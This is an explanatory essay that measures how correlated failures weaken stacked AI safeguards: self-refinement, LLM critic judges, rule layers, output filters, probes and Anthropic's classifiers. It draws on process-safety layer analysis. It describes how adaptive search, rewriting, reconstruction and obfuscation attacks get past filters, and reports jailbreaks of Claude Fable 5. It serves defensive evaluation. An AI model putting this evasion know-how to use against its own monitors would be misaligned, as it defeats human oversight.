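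The later layers then need new tests. Suppose a filter catches nine of the agent's ten original proposals, and the loop removes four of those nine. The filter now checks six proposals and still misses the same one, so its miss rate has risen from 10 to 17 per cent. An analyst who used the old rate would expect 0.6 harmful commands a year to get through, but the actual number is still 1, as it was before the firm added self-refinement.

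## Critic wrappers and the cases they miss together

A firm that doesn't trust a model to review its own work can have another model review it. A critic from a different company has its own weights and prompt, and it didn't produce the plan it is judging. Even so, several critics in a stack may miss the same harmful commands, so a second critic adds little protection. A critic may also do worst on the commands that its base model gets wrong. Researchers have measured the overlap in errors between critics more carefully than the overlap between a critic and its base model.

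### One rule layer and four judges

Yang tested layers on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as commands that destroy data or expose passwords. These are test cases, not actions from real work. According to their labels, the layers should block 560, allow 379 and attach a warning to 180.

The rule layer consists of 174 text patterns from AgentTrust, software that Yang developed to check agents' actions. Four language models served as judges, the role that a critic plays in a wrapper: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each judge read the proposed action without its human-written description, which often gave the answer away. The judge then replied allow, warn, block or review, where "review" passes the decision to a person.

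Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions (10.5 per cent). If they had failed independently, about 6 actions (1.1 per cent) would have got past both, but 29 did (5.2 per cent). The rule layer missed 75 actions (13.4 per cent). Only 7 of those (1.3 per cent of the 560) also got past Opus, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if the two had failed independently.

From a test of Opus alone, an analyst would have expected it to reduce missed actions by a factor of 9.5 in either stack. Opus missed 29 of the 59 actions that Haiku had missed, a reduction by a factor of 2. It missed 7 of the 75 that the rule layer had missed, a factor of almost 11, although with so few joint misses the true factor could easily be half or double that.

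A request for human review counts as a catch in those figures but as a miss in the table. Counting it as a miss suits a firm with no reviewers. "Equivalent layers" means Yang's n, which is 2 for two independent layers. The "floor" is the lowest value n could have taken.

| Stack | Actions that every layer misses | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
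| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 31 | 1.34 | 1.07 |
| Haiku, Sonnet and Opus | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

Across the six pairs of judges, the miss correlation φ ranged from 0.33 to 0.60, with a median of 0.43, and the pairs were worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers. For the four pairs that combined the rule layer with a judge, φ ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, with a median of 0.01, and the pairs were worth 1.86 to 2.09 layers. The gap remains when each φ is divided by its largest possible value, with medians of 0.50 for the pairs of judges and 0.02 for the pairs with the rule layer.

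The rule layer with any single judge missed between 7 and 14 actions, fewer than the 19 that got past all four judges together. If reviews count as catches, however, the four judges together missed only 5 actions and did better than three of the four combinations of the rule layer with one judge.

### A judge from a third company

GPT-5.5 paired with a Claude model counted as 1.34 to 1.44 layers, slightly more than the 1.22 to 1.32 for two Claude models. Yang does not attribute the difference to pairing models from different companies, because the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older, poorly documented collection and GPT-5.5 flagged cases for human review far more often than the other models.

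For a cleaner comparison, Yang ran a DeepSeek model on 431 of the harmful actions. Its φ with the other four judges was between 0.40 and 0.50, and each pair was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5, which come from different companies in different countries, were worth 1.26, within the range for two Claude models. DeepSeek and the rule layer had a φ of 0.06 and were worth 1.83 layers. In this test, changing the kind of mechanism therefore helped much more than changing the supplier, which gained almost nothing.

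A layer's own accuracy also did not predict how much it would add. For each of the four possible stacks of three judges, Yang counted how many of the stack's missed actions one further layer would catch. The table adds up the four counts, so the same action can be counted more than once.

| Added layer | Its own miss rate | Extra catches |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
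| Fourth judge (average of the four) | 13.3% | 22 |
| Simple blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The fourth judge was about as accurate as the rule layer but added a quarter as much to the stack. (With reviews counted as catches, the totals are 21 and 31.) The extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth when it was tested separately. They stopped no additional actions in the stack, because the judges already caught everything the new rules caught.

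### What the rule layer's result depends on

The rule layer had an advantage on most of these actions. Its developers used 129 of the 560 to tune the rules. Another 344 come from a collection they wrote later, adding a rule whenever a case exposed a gap. The added rules probably made little difference, since results on that collection barely changed when Yang restored the earlier rules. The rule layer missed only about 6 per cent of the actions in these two groups, but 46 of the remaining 87 (52.9 per cent). Those 87 involve cloud accounts, databases and software supply chains, which the default rules were not designed to cover.

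If a layer misses 52.9 per cent of cases and its misses are independent of the other layers', it reduces risk by a factor of at most 1.9. To earn a tenfold credit, a layer therefore needs to be good at stopping the harm in the scenario as well as having a low correlation with the other layers. LOPA's specificity test already supports this, since an analyst would not credit a list of file-deletion patterns as protection against a stolen cloud password.

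Yang also could not show that the rule layer and the judges fail independently. Finding no correlation does not establish independence, especially with only 7 to 14 joint misses. Yang tested for independence with odds ratios, which here compare the odds that a judge misses an action when the rules have missed it with the odds when the rules have caught it. A value of 1 means independence, and Yang decided before the test that a true value between 0.5 and 2 would be close enough. No pair passed after correction for multiple tests. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with any odds ratio from 0.31 to 10. The rule layer and the judges did pass a looser test based on φ, but Yang discarded it because a pair of judges that plainly failed together also passed.

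The contrast between rules and judges also depends on pooling the three groups of actions. Within each group, rule pairs scored higher than judge pairs, but the margins of error mostly overlapped.

The gap was smaller on another team's test cases. Yang ran the rules and three Claude judges on 558 risky shell scripts from RedCode-Exec, a public collection. The rules missed 431 scripts, and the judges each missed between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, the rule pairs scored 0.43 to 0.49, down from 0.86 to 1.10 on the original actions, and the judge pairs scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rule pairs were still closer to independence than the judge pairs, but an analyst who applied the first result to the second collection would have multiplied miss rates that were far from independent.

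It is unsettled why the judges fail together. Some actions may be hard for any language model, or the judges may have learned the same errors from similar training. The cause matters to a firm choosing a critic, because a differently trained model could help with learned errors but not with actions that are hard for every model. Yang estimated how hard each action was from the number of other layers that missed it. Difficulty accounted for 32 to 62 per cent of the excess joint misses, depending on the layers and the definition of a miss, and the remainder doesn't prove that similar training is responsible. Disguise doesn't seem to explain the joint misses, since two judges missed encoded or indirect commands together less often than plain ones, though there were few such cases.

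Yang's test also left out attackers who adapt. An attacker who knows the patterns can write a command that matches none of them and include text in it that misleads the judges.

### The same wrong answers from different companies

Studies of much larger groups of models also find that models from different companies often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used models' recorded answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often each pair chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if errors were random. On another, with 349 models and usually more options, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent if errors were random.

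After allowing for the other factors Kim and colleagues recorded, sharing a developer raised agreement between models by only 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Accuracy mattered more on the first, and on both leaderboards more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even across companies. Supplier names can also be misleading. A Google model and one from Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection.

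*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of overlap that corrects for the agreement two accurate models would reach by chance. It also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If the trend continues, upgrading both the base model and the critic will make each less likely to fail, but their remaining failures will overlap more.

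An analyst can't use these agreement rates as φ in the formula for a joint miss rate, because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and φ also depends on how often both are wrong. If a critic replies only "allow" or "block", wrong verdicts on a harmful command always agree, because "allow" is the only wrong verdict. The agreement rates matter most for a critic that checks an answer by working it out again, because it approves a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake.

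Two 2026 studies show how shared errors weaken panels of models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. When they failed, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average φ of 0.39, close to the median for Yang's judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1 per cent, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

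Unlike a panel that votes, a wrapper can let any single critic block an answer. For 98.4 per cent of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, so this rule would have flagged nearly every error. But it would also block correct answers whenever one model objected wrongly, which a firm with 15 critics would soon find intolerable.

### Programs that coding agents wrote

Two research groups have asked Knight and Leveson's question about code that language models write. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used five agent systems running 23 models to write the anti-missile program from its original specification, with each model writing it in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-test screening that Knight and Leveson used. In a million further tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed,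 but two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

Programs written by different agent systems often failed on the same tests. Of the 158 pairs from different systems in which both programs had some failures, 87 failed on exactly the same tests. Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake. The specification requires the smallest circle that encloses three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. A few other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification.

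The vote among three programs cut average failures by about two-thirds, but it couldn't remove failures the programs shared. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, and two sound partners outvoted it. The worst group of three still failed 419 tests, and in each of the three languages, programs failed together on that same number of tests.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used a broader set of 224 programming problems and 12 models. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30 per cent. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or prompt style. Running one critic model under several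 differently worded prompts is therefore a weak source of variety.

### Whether a critic misses its own base model's errors

In Yang's test, no judge reviewed an action proposed by itself or a closely related model. The test measures how well a second critic catches what the first one missed. To judge whether a critic is independent of the initiating event, the analyst also needs the critic's miss rate on the base model's mistakes.

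In the closest test, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *Verification Mirage*) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and collected the wrong answers. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six in a fresh context, without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how readily each model approves answers and how convincing each model's errors are, they found that all six were more likely to approve their own errors than the other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53.

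If a critic missed 10 per cent of other models' errors, it would reduce the errors that get through by a factor of 10. An odds ratio of 2.32 would raise its miss rate on its own errors to about 20 per cent, and one of 8.53 would raise it to about 49 per cent, lowering the factor to about 5 and 2 respectively. The actual models did much worse than this example, approving 71 per cent of their own wrong answers on average. Jin and colleagues found lower rates with general-purpose images than with medical ones. The odds ratios can't be applied directly to a coding agent, but they show that giving a model a fresh context and hiding the author don't make it an independent critic of its own answers.

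Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared a model checking itself, its relatives and unrelated models, on tasks such as mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Their measure of benefit is

gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct)

If a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly, and 85 per cent of the answers that the checker accepts are correct, the gain from checking is 15 percentage points. The gain was smallest when a model checked itself, larger when it checked another model in the same family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family. More capable models were more likely to accept a wrong answer from themselves or a model in the same family, and slightly less likely to accept one from an unrelated model. One explanation Lu and colleagues suggest is that reasoning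 models already check their work while answering, so a further check by the same model finds little new. Signs of such checking appeared in 96 per cent of answers from the Qwen3 family and in 1 to 2 per cent of those from two older families.

This result is compatible with Yang's because the two studies tested different things. Lu and colleagues varied the critic's relationship to the model it checks, and found that using a critic from a different family helped. Yang compared pairs of critics and found that choosing the two from different companies hardly helped. A firm that runs one critic therefore has a reason to choose it from outside the base model's family, but much less reason to expect that adding a second critic from yet another company will multiply the protection.

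An outside critic may help partly because it is a better reviewer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) extended the earlier experiment on 150 planted errors to reviewers from other companies. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the material. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent of the errors, while two reviews by Opus found 42.7 per cent. But the mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain could come from GPT-5.4's skill at this task. A cheaper outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Opus reviewing its own work. Even the mixed pair missed 43 per cent of the errors, and the experiment again used planted errors rather than ones Opus had made itself.

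The base model's quality also affects how often the critic misses errors. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote solutions with 15 that checked them. Weak models often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which checkers rejected easily. Stronger models made fewer of these. A firm that upgrades its base model may therefore get fewer harmful proposals but a higher miss rate from the same critic, because the remaining harmful proposals look more sensible.

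### Judges that favour their own output

A critic might approve mistakes made by models in its own family because it gives higher scores to text like its own. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled theirs, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

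Later work suggests that much of what researchers had called self-preference came mostly from judges' uncertainty about questions they could not answer themselves. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at cases in which a judge chose its own answer over a rival's better one. When they replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model, the judge often still chose the bad answer. On average, these choices accounted for 89.6 per cent of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance.

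That explanation is no more reassuring, because a critic with the same knowledge gaps as the base model will pass the resulting mistakes whoever made them. The odds ratios that Jin and colleagues found may also reflect these shared gaps, since a model judging its own errors is facing questions it has already answered wrongly. Removing signs of authorship would not help the critic catch mistakes that come from those gaps.

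Removing author labels is still sensible, because they can change a verdict. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task with no correct answer and found that self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know the source. Judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. Khullar and colleagues had found that an explicit label made little difference to ratings of code and computer actions, so the effect probably depends on the task. A wrapper can avoid any such effect, with no downside, by leaving the author's name out of the critic's prompt.

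### Reviewers who read the same evidence

Two critics from unrelated companies can also fail together if both are given the same false information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) studies panels of reviewers that must approve an action, such as removing a copy of a database, before software carries it out. If approval takes three votes out of five, and three of the reviewers rely on the same out-of-date monitoring feed (a shared sensor, in LOPA's terms), a single fault can get an unsafe action approved.

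He and Yu measure a panel by the smallest number of separate faults that could together reach enough reviewers to approve an action. They call this number the structural epistemic cut, κ. If approval takes m votes and no single fault reaches more than r reviewers, then

m/r, rounded up ≤ κ ≤ m

In the example, m and r are both 3, so κ can be as low as 1. It is 1 because the feed reaches exactly three reviewers. Adding two more reviewers while still requiring three approvals can't raise κ, since the same three can still approve the action. Replacing the models won't raise κ either if they all still read the old feed. If a panel had two copies of one model with separate sources of evidence and needed both to approve, its κ would be 2, provided the list of possible faults excludes a flaw in the model itself.

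The measure's main weakness is that κ counts only the faults that somebody has listed, so discovering a shared source can lower it but never raise it. Two reviewers may query different services and appear separate until an engineer notices that both services read the same database. κ also doesn't measure how likely the faults are, so a panel that needs two faults to fail is still poorly protected if both are common. He and Yu support the argument with proofs and with simulations of a programmed fault, which show how a shared error spreads through a panel but not how often real reviewers share one.

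In most critic wrappers, an action goes ahead only if every critic approves it. Suppose three critics from three companies review the command to delete "old_exports", and each sees only the administrator's request and the folder's name. The misleading name reaches all three, so κ is 1. Adding a fourth critic with the same prompt would leave κ at 1. If one of the three instead reads the backup records, the name reaches only two of them, and the deletion goes through only if the third review also fails for another reason.

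The main argument for a critic that runs on the base model is also that it can use better evidence. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a system in which a model checks work from the same model, and gives reasons why this can succeed. The checker can compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree. It can concentrate on one claim, follow a checklist that people compiled from earlier failures, and look up a source or repeat a calculation when the first attempt did not. Jin and colleagues got a similar benefit from narrower questions. When a model was asked to answer again without seeing its first answer, it reproduced the error, or one compatible with it, 79 per cent of the time. Asking it to check one visible detail that would separate the answer from an alternative reduced wrong approvals by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that hid the answer.

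A critic that runs on the same model as the coding agent, but can list the folder's contents and search the backups for a second copy, may catch more mistaken deletions than a critic on a different model that sees only the folder's name. How much more it catches depends on whether it recognises last year's customer records when it finds them. A firm can test this by giving the critic deletions that the agent itself wrongly proposed.

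## Output filters and the inputs that defeat them

An output filter has a narrower job than a critic, because its developer trains it to recognise particular kinds of harmful text. It depends less on the base model than the other two kinds of layer do, so it is the strongest candidate for an independent protection layer. But it counts as one only for the kinds of input on which it still stops harmful outputs that the base model lets through.

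### Seven safeguards and two attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. They took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, attacked the bare model and each safeguard separately, and ran everything three times, for 300 attempts per safeguard. They mainly targeted Vicuna because its safety training is weak, and nobody can tell whether two safeguards fail together if attacks almost never succeed.

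The main attack was an automated search that tried about 720 candidate prompts per request and adapted to the safeguard it faced. The second attack used a language model to rewrite prompts and tried about 24 per request. The table gives the percentage of attempts that got harmful content out of Vicuna, and the percentage of 100 harmless requests that went unanswered.

| Safeguard | What it does | Search | Rewriting | Harmless requests refused |
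|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74 | 22 | 8 |
| Refusal prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75 | 7 | 39 |
| Early-layer probe | Scores the model's internal state | 75 | 21 | 15 |
| Anomaly statistic | Blocks prompts with odd surface patterns | 74 | 24 | 8 |
| Middle-layer probe | Scores the model's internal state | 73 | 21 | 26 |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts that the model rates as improbable text | 72 | 24 | 8 |
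| Perturbation aggregator | Runs altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority | 65 | 19 | 20 |
| Guard classifier | Labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe | 3 | 19 | 26 |

Only the guard classifier judges the model's answers against a safety policy, so it is the one output filter in the strict sense. The perturbation aggregator checks only whether the answers are refusals. The search's attack success rate fell from 74 per cent to 3 per cent with the guard classifier and to 65 per cent with the perturbation aggregator. The other five safeguards made no measurable difference.

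The rewriting attack was much weaker overall, yet it got past the guard 19 per cent of the time. It had a thirtieth of the tries, so a bigger budget can't be the reason. The guard reduced the attack's successes by a factor of only about 1.2, since 78 per cent of attempts failed with no safeguard and 81 per cent, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, failed against the guard. The true factor may be somewhat higher, because the attacks on each safeguard started from the prompts found against the bare model and then kept searching.

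The refusal prompt did nothing against the search but cut the rewriting attack's success to 7 per cent. It has no detector and works only by changing how the base model responds, so a strict analyst would not count it as independent protection. A firm that kept the guard and dropped the refusal prompt after the search test would have lost the better protection against the rewriting attack.

The likelihood filter's performance depended even more on the attack. It blocked every prompt that carried one fixed adversarial suffix, but none of the 100 prompts it received from the search. In LOPA, an analyst could treat each kind of attack as a separate scenario with its own credit, but the firm can't control which kind it faces.

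A filter's block rate over all attack prompts can also overstate the protection it adds. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but hardly changed how many attacks succeeded, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. A filter's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is its miss rate on inputs that get past the base model.

### Overlap with no safeguard present

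Alotaibi and Ahmed also checked whether the safeguards missed the same harmful requests. The correlation between misses (φ) ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 across the 15 pairs that excluded the guard, which looks like evidence of shared weaknesses.

They then applied the same measure to the undefended model, comparing the requests on which different runs of the search succeeded. The three pairs of runs had φ values of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62, although the model had no safeguards whose failures could overlap. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and any two attacks will tend to succeed on the easy ones.

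Five pairs of safeguards had a φ above 0.62, the largest by 0.026, but the three control values were spread over 0.094. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore can't attribute the overlap to the safeguards' designs, nor can they call the safeguards independent, because a φ near 0.6 is far from 0. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded against the bare model lowered the average φ from 0.585 to 0.171, so the difficulty of the requests accounts for about 71 per cent of it. The remainder is too small and uncertain to show which pairs share a weakness. On Llama-2 the control values ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too widely for any comparison.

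These figures compare requests, and the attack used different prompts against each safeguard. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts, the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a φ of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always including the undefended model in such a test. This reveals the problem, since each of these safeguards also had a φ of 1 with the undefended model.

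### All seven at once

With all seven safeguards running together on Vicuna, 7 of 300 attacks succeeded. The guard alone let through 9, so the other six safeguards stopped at most two more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Without the guard, the remaining six safeguards together let through 57 per cent of attacks, compared with 65 per cent for the best of them alone, the perturbation aggregator. But when the six were tested separately, only 47 per cent of the requests got past all of them, so the stack did worse than those tests suggested it would. Four stacks of two safeguards also did worse than the separate tests suggested, and none did better than its more effective safeguard alone.

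The stack also refused more harmless requests than separate tests of its safeguards would predict. If it had refused exactly those requests that at least one safeguard refused alone, it would have refused 60 of the 100 harmless requests. It refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. On 400 harmless requests from another benchmark, the predicted refusal rate was 90 per cent and the actual rate was 99.5 per cent.

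The safeguards' separate refusals overlapped, so the predicted combined refusal rate was 60 per cent, rather than the 81 per cent expected if they had been independent. But interactions between the safeguards pushed the actual rate above 81 per cent. The refusal prompt and the aggregator change what the base model reads, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. A firm that chooses filters by their separate false-refusal rates may therefore find the combined system unusable.

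On Llama-2 the full stack stopped all 300 attacks, but it also refused all 500 harmless requests, so in this test it did no better than a filter that blocks everything.

Both models date from 2023 and have about seven billion parameters, so these percentages are weak evidence about a current commercial system. The dependence on the attack is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic has also found it in filters that had far more training.

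### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The developers write a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates examples of both, along with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks, and the developers train classifiers on the results. One classifier checks the user's request. Another scores the base model's answer after each new token, and code stops the answer if the score crosses a threshold.

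An estimated 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version, trying to find a universal jailbreak, one method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded, even though an answer needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's to count as a success. But this version refused about 44 per cent of ordinary requests, too many for use in a product.

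Sharma and colleagues also measured what each part contributed on a random sample of the attackers' prompts. The base model, with its ordinary safety training, gave harmful answers to about 14 per cent. Adding the request classifier lowered this to 2 per cent, and adding the answer classifier lowered it to 0.5 per cent. The answer classifier therefore stopped three-quarters of the harmful answers that remained. An analyst needs this figure, which is a reduction by a factor of 4 and falls below LOPA's usual threshold of 10, although the two classifiers together achieved a factor of 28.

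One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software fault. The answer classifier detected harmful content, but the final element, which should have cut off the output, kept sending the user up to 128 more tokens. A probability of failure on demand (PFD) calculated from the classifier's labels alone would have left out this fault, just as a relief valve's own PFD leaves out the closed block valve that isolates it.

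A later version, designed for practical use and focused on chemical weapons, lowered the success rate of automated attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. The computation it required and its false refusals still limited its use. According to Anthropic, a public challenge to break the system produced one universal jailbreak.

Further testing found two classes of attack that got past this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* calls them reconstruction and output obfuscation. Both tend to impair the base model, so an attacker who gets past the filter may get a worse answer. Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent under one such attack and to 32 per cent under another. The researchers find this only somewhat reassuring, because attackers could probably find versions that reduce the model's performance less.

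The researchers then compared four systems, including a rebuilt version of the original pair of classifiers. Testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it worked on more than five of them.

| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost (pair = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
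| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is certain, but the improvement in robustness from the first row to the last is less so. If the newest system were as weak as the oldest, testers would find an average of about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12 per cent of the time. Skilled attackers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

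None of these rates is a probability of failure on demand (PFD). The attempts include every failed experiment made while developing a working attack, but someone who finds one can keep using it until the developer notices. The filter's protection may fall from nearly perfect against the first such user to none against the hundredth.

The refusal rates are also hard to compare directly. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard left 26 per cent of harmless requests unanswered, while Anthropic's newest system refuses 0.05 per cent of traffic. But the first figure comes from requests written to resemble harmful ones, and it includes the 8 per cent that the model refused without the guard. The second comes from ordinary traffic, most of which has nothing to do with subjects like nerve agents.

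### Two stages that make one layer

The two systems in the table that use the least compute each have two stages that form a single protection layer, though an analyst could easily count them as two. In the newer system, a probe that needs little compute scores every exchange and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a second stage, which adds a larger classifier. The system blocks an exchange only if the first stage passes it on and the second scores it as harmful, so a harmful exchange gets through if either stage misses it.

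If m₁ is the share of harmful exchanges that the first stage fails to pass on, and m₂ is the share of the others that the second stage clears, then

PFD = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

If the first stage misses 2 per cent and the second misses 5 per cent of what it receives, the system misses 6.9 per cent. Multiplying the two miss rates would give 0.1 per cent, about one-seventieth of the correct figure.

Plant engineers call this arrangement two-out-of-two voting, where a shutdown needs both sensors to agree. They use it to prevent needless shutdowns and accept that it makes missed ones more likely. Anthropic benefits similarly because the first stage refuses nothing itself, so its developers can set it to flag exchanges freely without annoying users. The cascade is a single layer and should have one PFD, measured from end to end.

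### Filters that read the model's internal state

Unlike a text filter, which needs only the words of the request and the answer, a probe needs the base model itself. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

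In LOPA's terms, the probe's sensor is inside the equipment whose failure it guards against. Code makes the decision and blocks the answer, whereas in self-refinement the model judges its own draft. But any input that disturbs the model's processing could also disturb the probe's readings, so a strict analyst would not credit the probe as an independent layer.

Anthropic found evidence against this. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as a classifier trained from the company's small Haiku model. Combining the two worked substantially better than either alone, and better than combining two text classifiers. The probe's scores also correlated less with the small classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Although the probe shared more with the base model than a second text classifier would, it shared less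 with the existing filter, which also matters when adding protection.

That comparison used a fixed set of attacks, none of them aimed at the probe, and the researchers used the same test data to choose how much weight to give each filter. They also correlated the filters' scores, which doesn't measure how many attacks both filters miss.

Anthropic claims that a model's internal state is much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results give reason not to rely on this. Their middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests to Vicuna, but none of the 300 prompts that a search had adapted to the probe.

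The two tests differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe read one layer of a small model, while Anthropic's reads every layer, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that probes that read fewer layers performed worse. The search could also check each candidate prompt against the probe, whereas a user of a commercial system learns only whether an answer came back. Probes may be hard to fool mainly for people who can't see their scores. If so, a probe that anyone can copy would give less protection to a firm running an open model.

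A probe also ties the filter to one version of the model. Alotaibi and Ahmed's three text-only filters each blocked the same share of attacks whichever model they protected. The middle-layer probe blocked none of the search's prompts on Vicuna and about half on Llama-2, though it never blocked a prompt that the search had successfully adapted to it. Whenever a firm updates its base model, it has to retrain the probe and measure it again. LOPA's requirement for management of change covers this situation.

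Probes may also detect something other than harm. The early-layer probe distinguished two collections of harmless text better than it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so it was largely detecting topics. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe to block about 1 per cent of general instructions, but it blocked 26 per cent of the benchmark's harmless requests.

Reading only text doesn't make a filter fully independent either. For their first human test, Sharma and colleagues trained the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model the classifiers protected. Such a filter has its own weights and task, but it inherits the gaps in what that model learned. Ghanem warns about this kind of shared lineage.

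### Filters in use on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a new set of classifiers. According to Anthropic, when they detect a restricted subject, the conversation normally continues with a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answering in Fable's place. Because the final element is another language model, the risk that remains after a successful detection depends on what that model can do.

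SC Media reports that in an automated test with simple hacking tasks, attacks succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6 per cent against Opus 4.8. Because the two figures come from different models, we can't tell how much of the roughly tenfold difference is due to the classifiers. That would require Fable 5's result on the same test with the classifiers switched off.

Participants in a public bounty programme made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks, but no universal one. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls breaking the cybersecurity filters extremely difficult but not impossible.

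Claims of a bypass began within days. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers one that the company rejected. In a separate report, Amazon researchers described how they got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. After learning of the report, the US government placed export controls on the model on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

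Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass exposed nothing dangerous, because several weaker models could produce the same results. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before. An analyst could give the classifier a factor of 100 against that technique, but could not use the figure to predict how well it will block the next one, which its inventor will have developed with the classifier in place.

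How much attackers learn from a filter also depends on whether they can tell that it has acted. Anthropic at first made one of Fable 5's safeguards invisible, so users didn't know when it had triggered. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, the company explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and ready sooner. It called the choice a mistake and made the safeguard visible. This was more honest to users, but it also gave attackers a signal they could use to search for inputs that defeat the safeguard.

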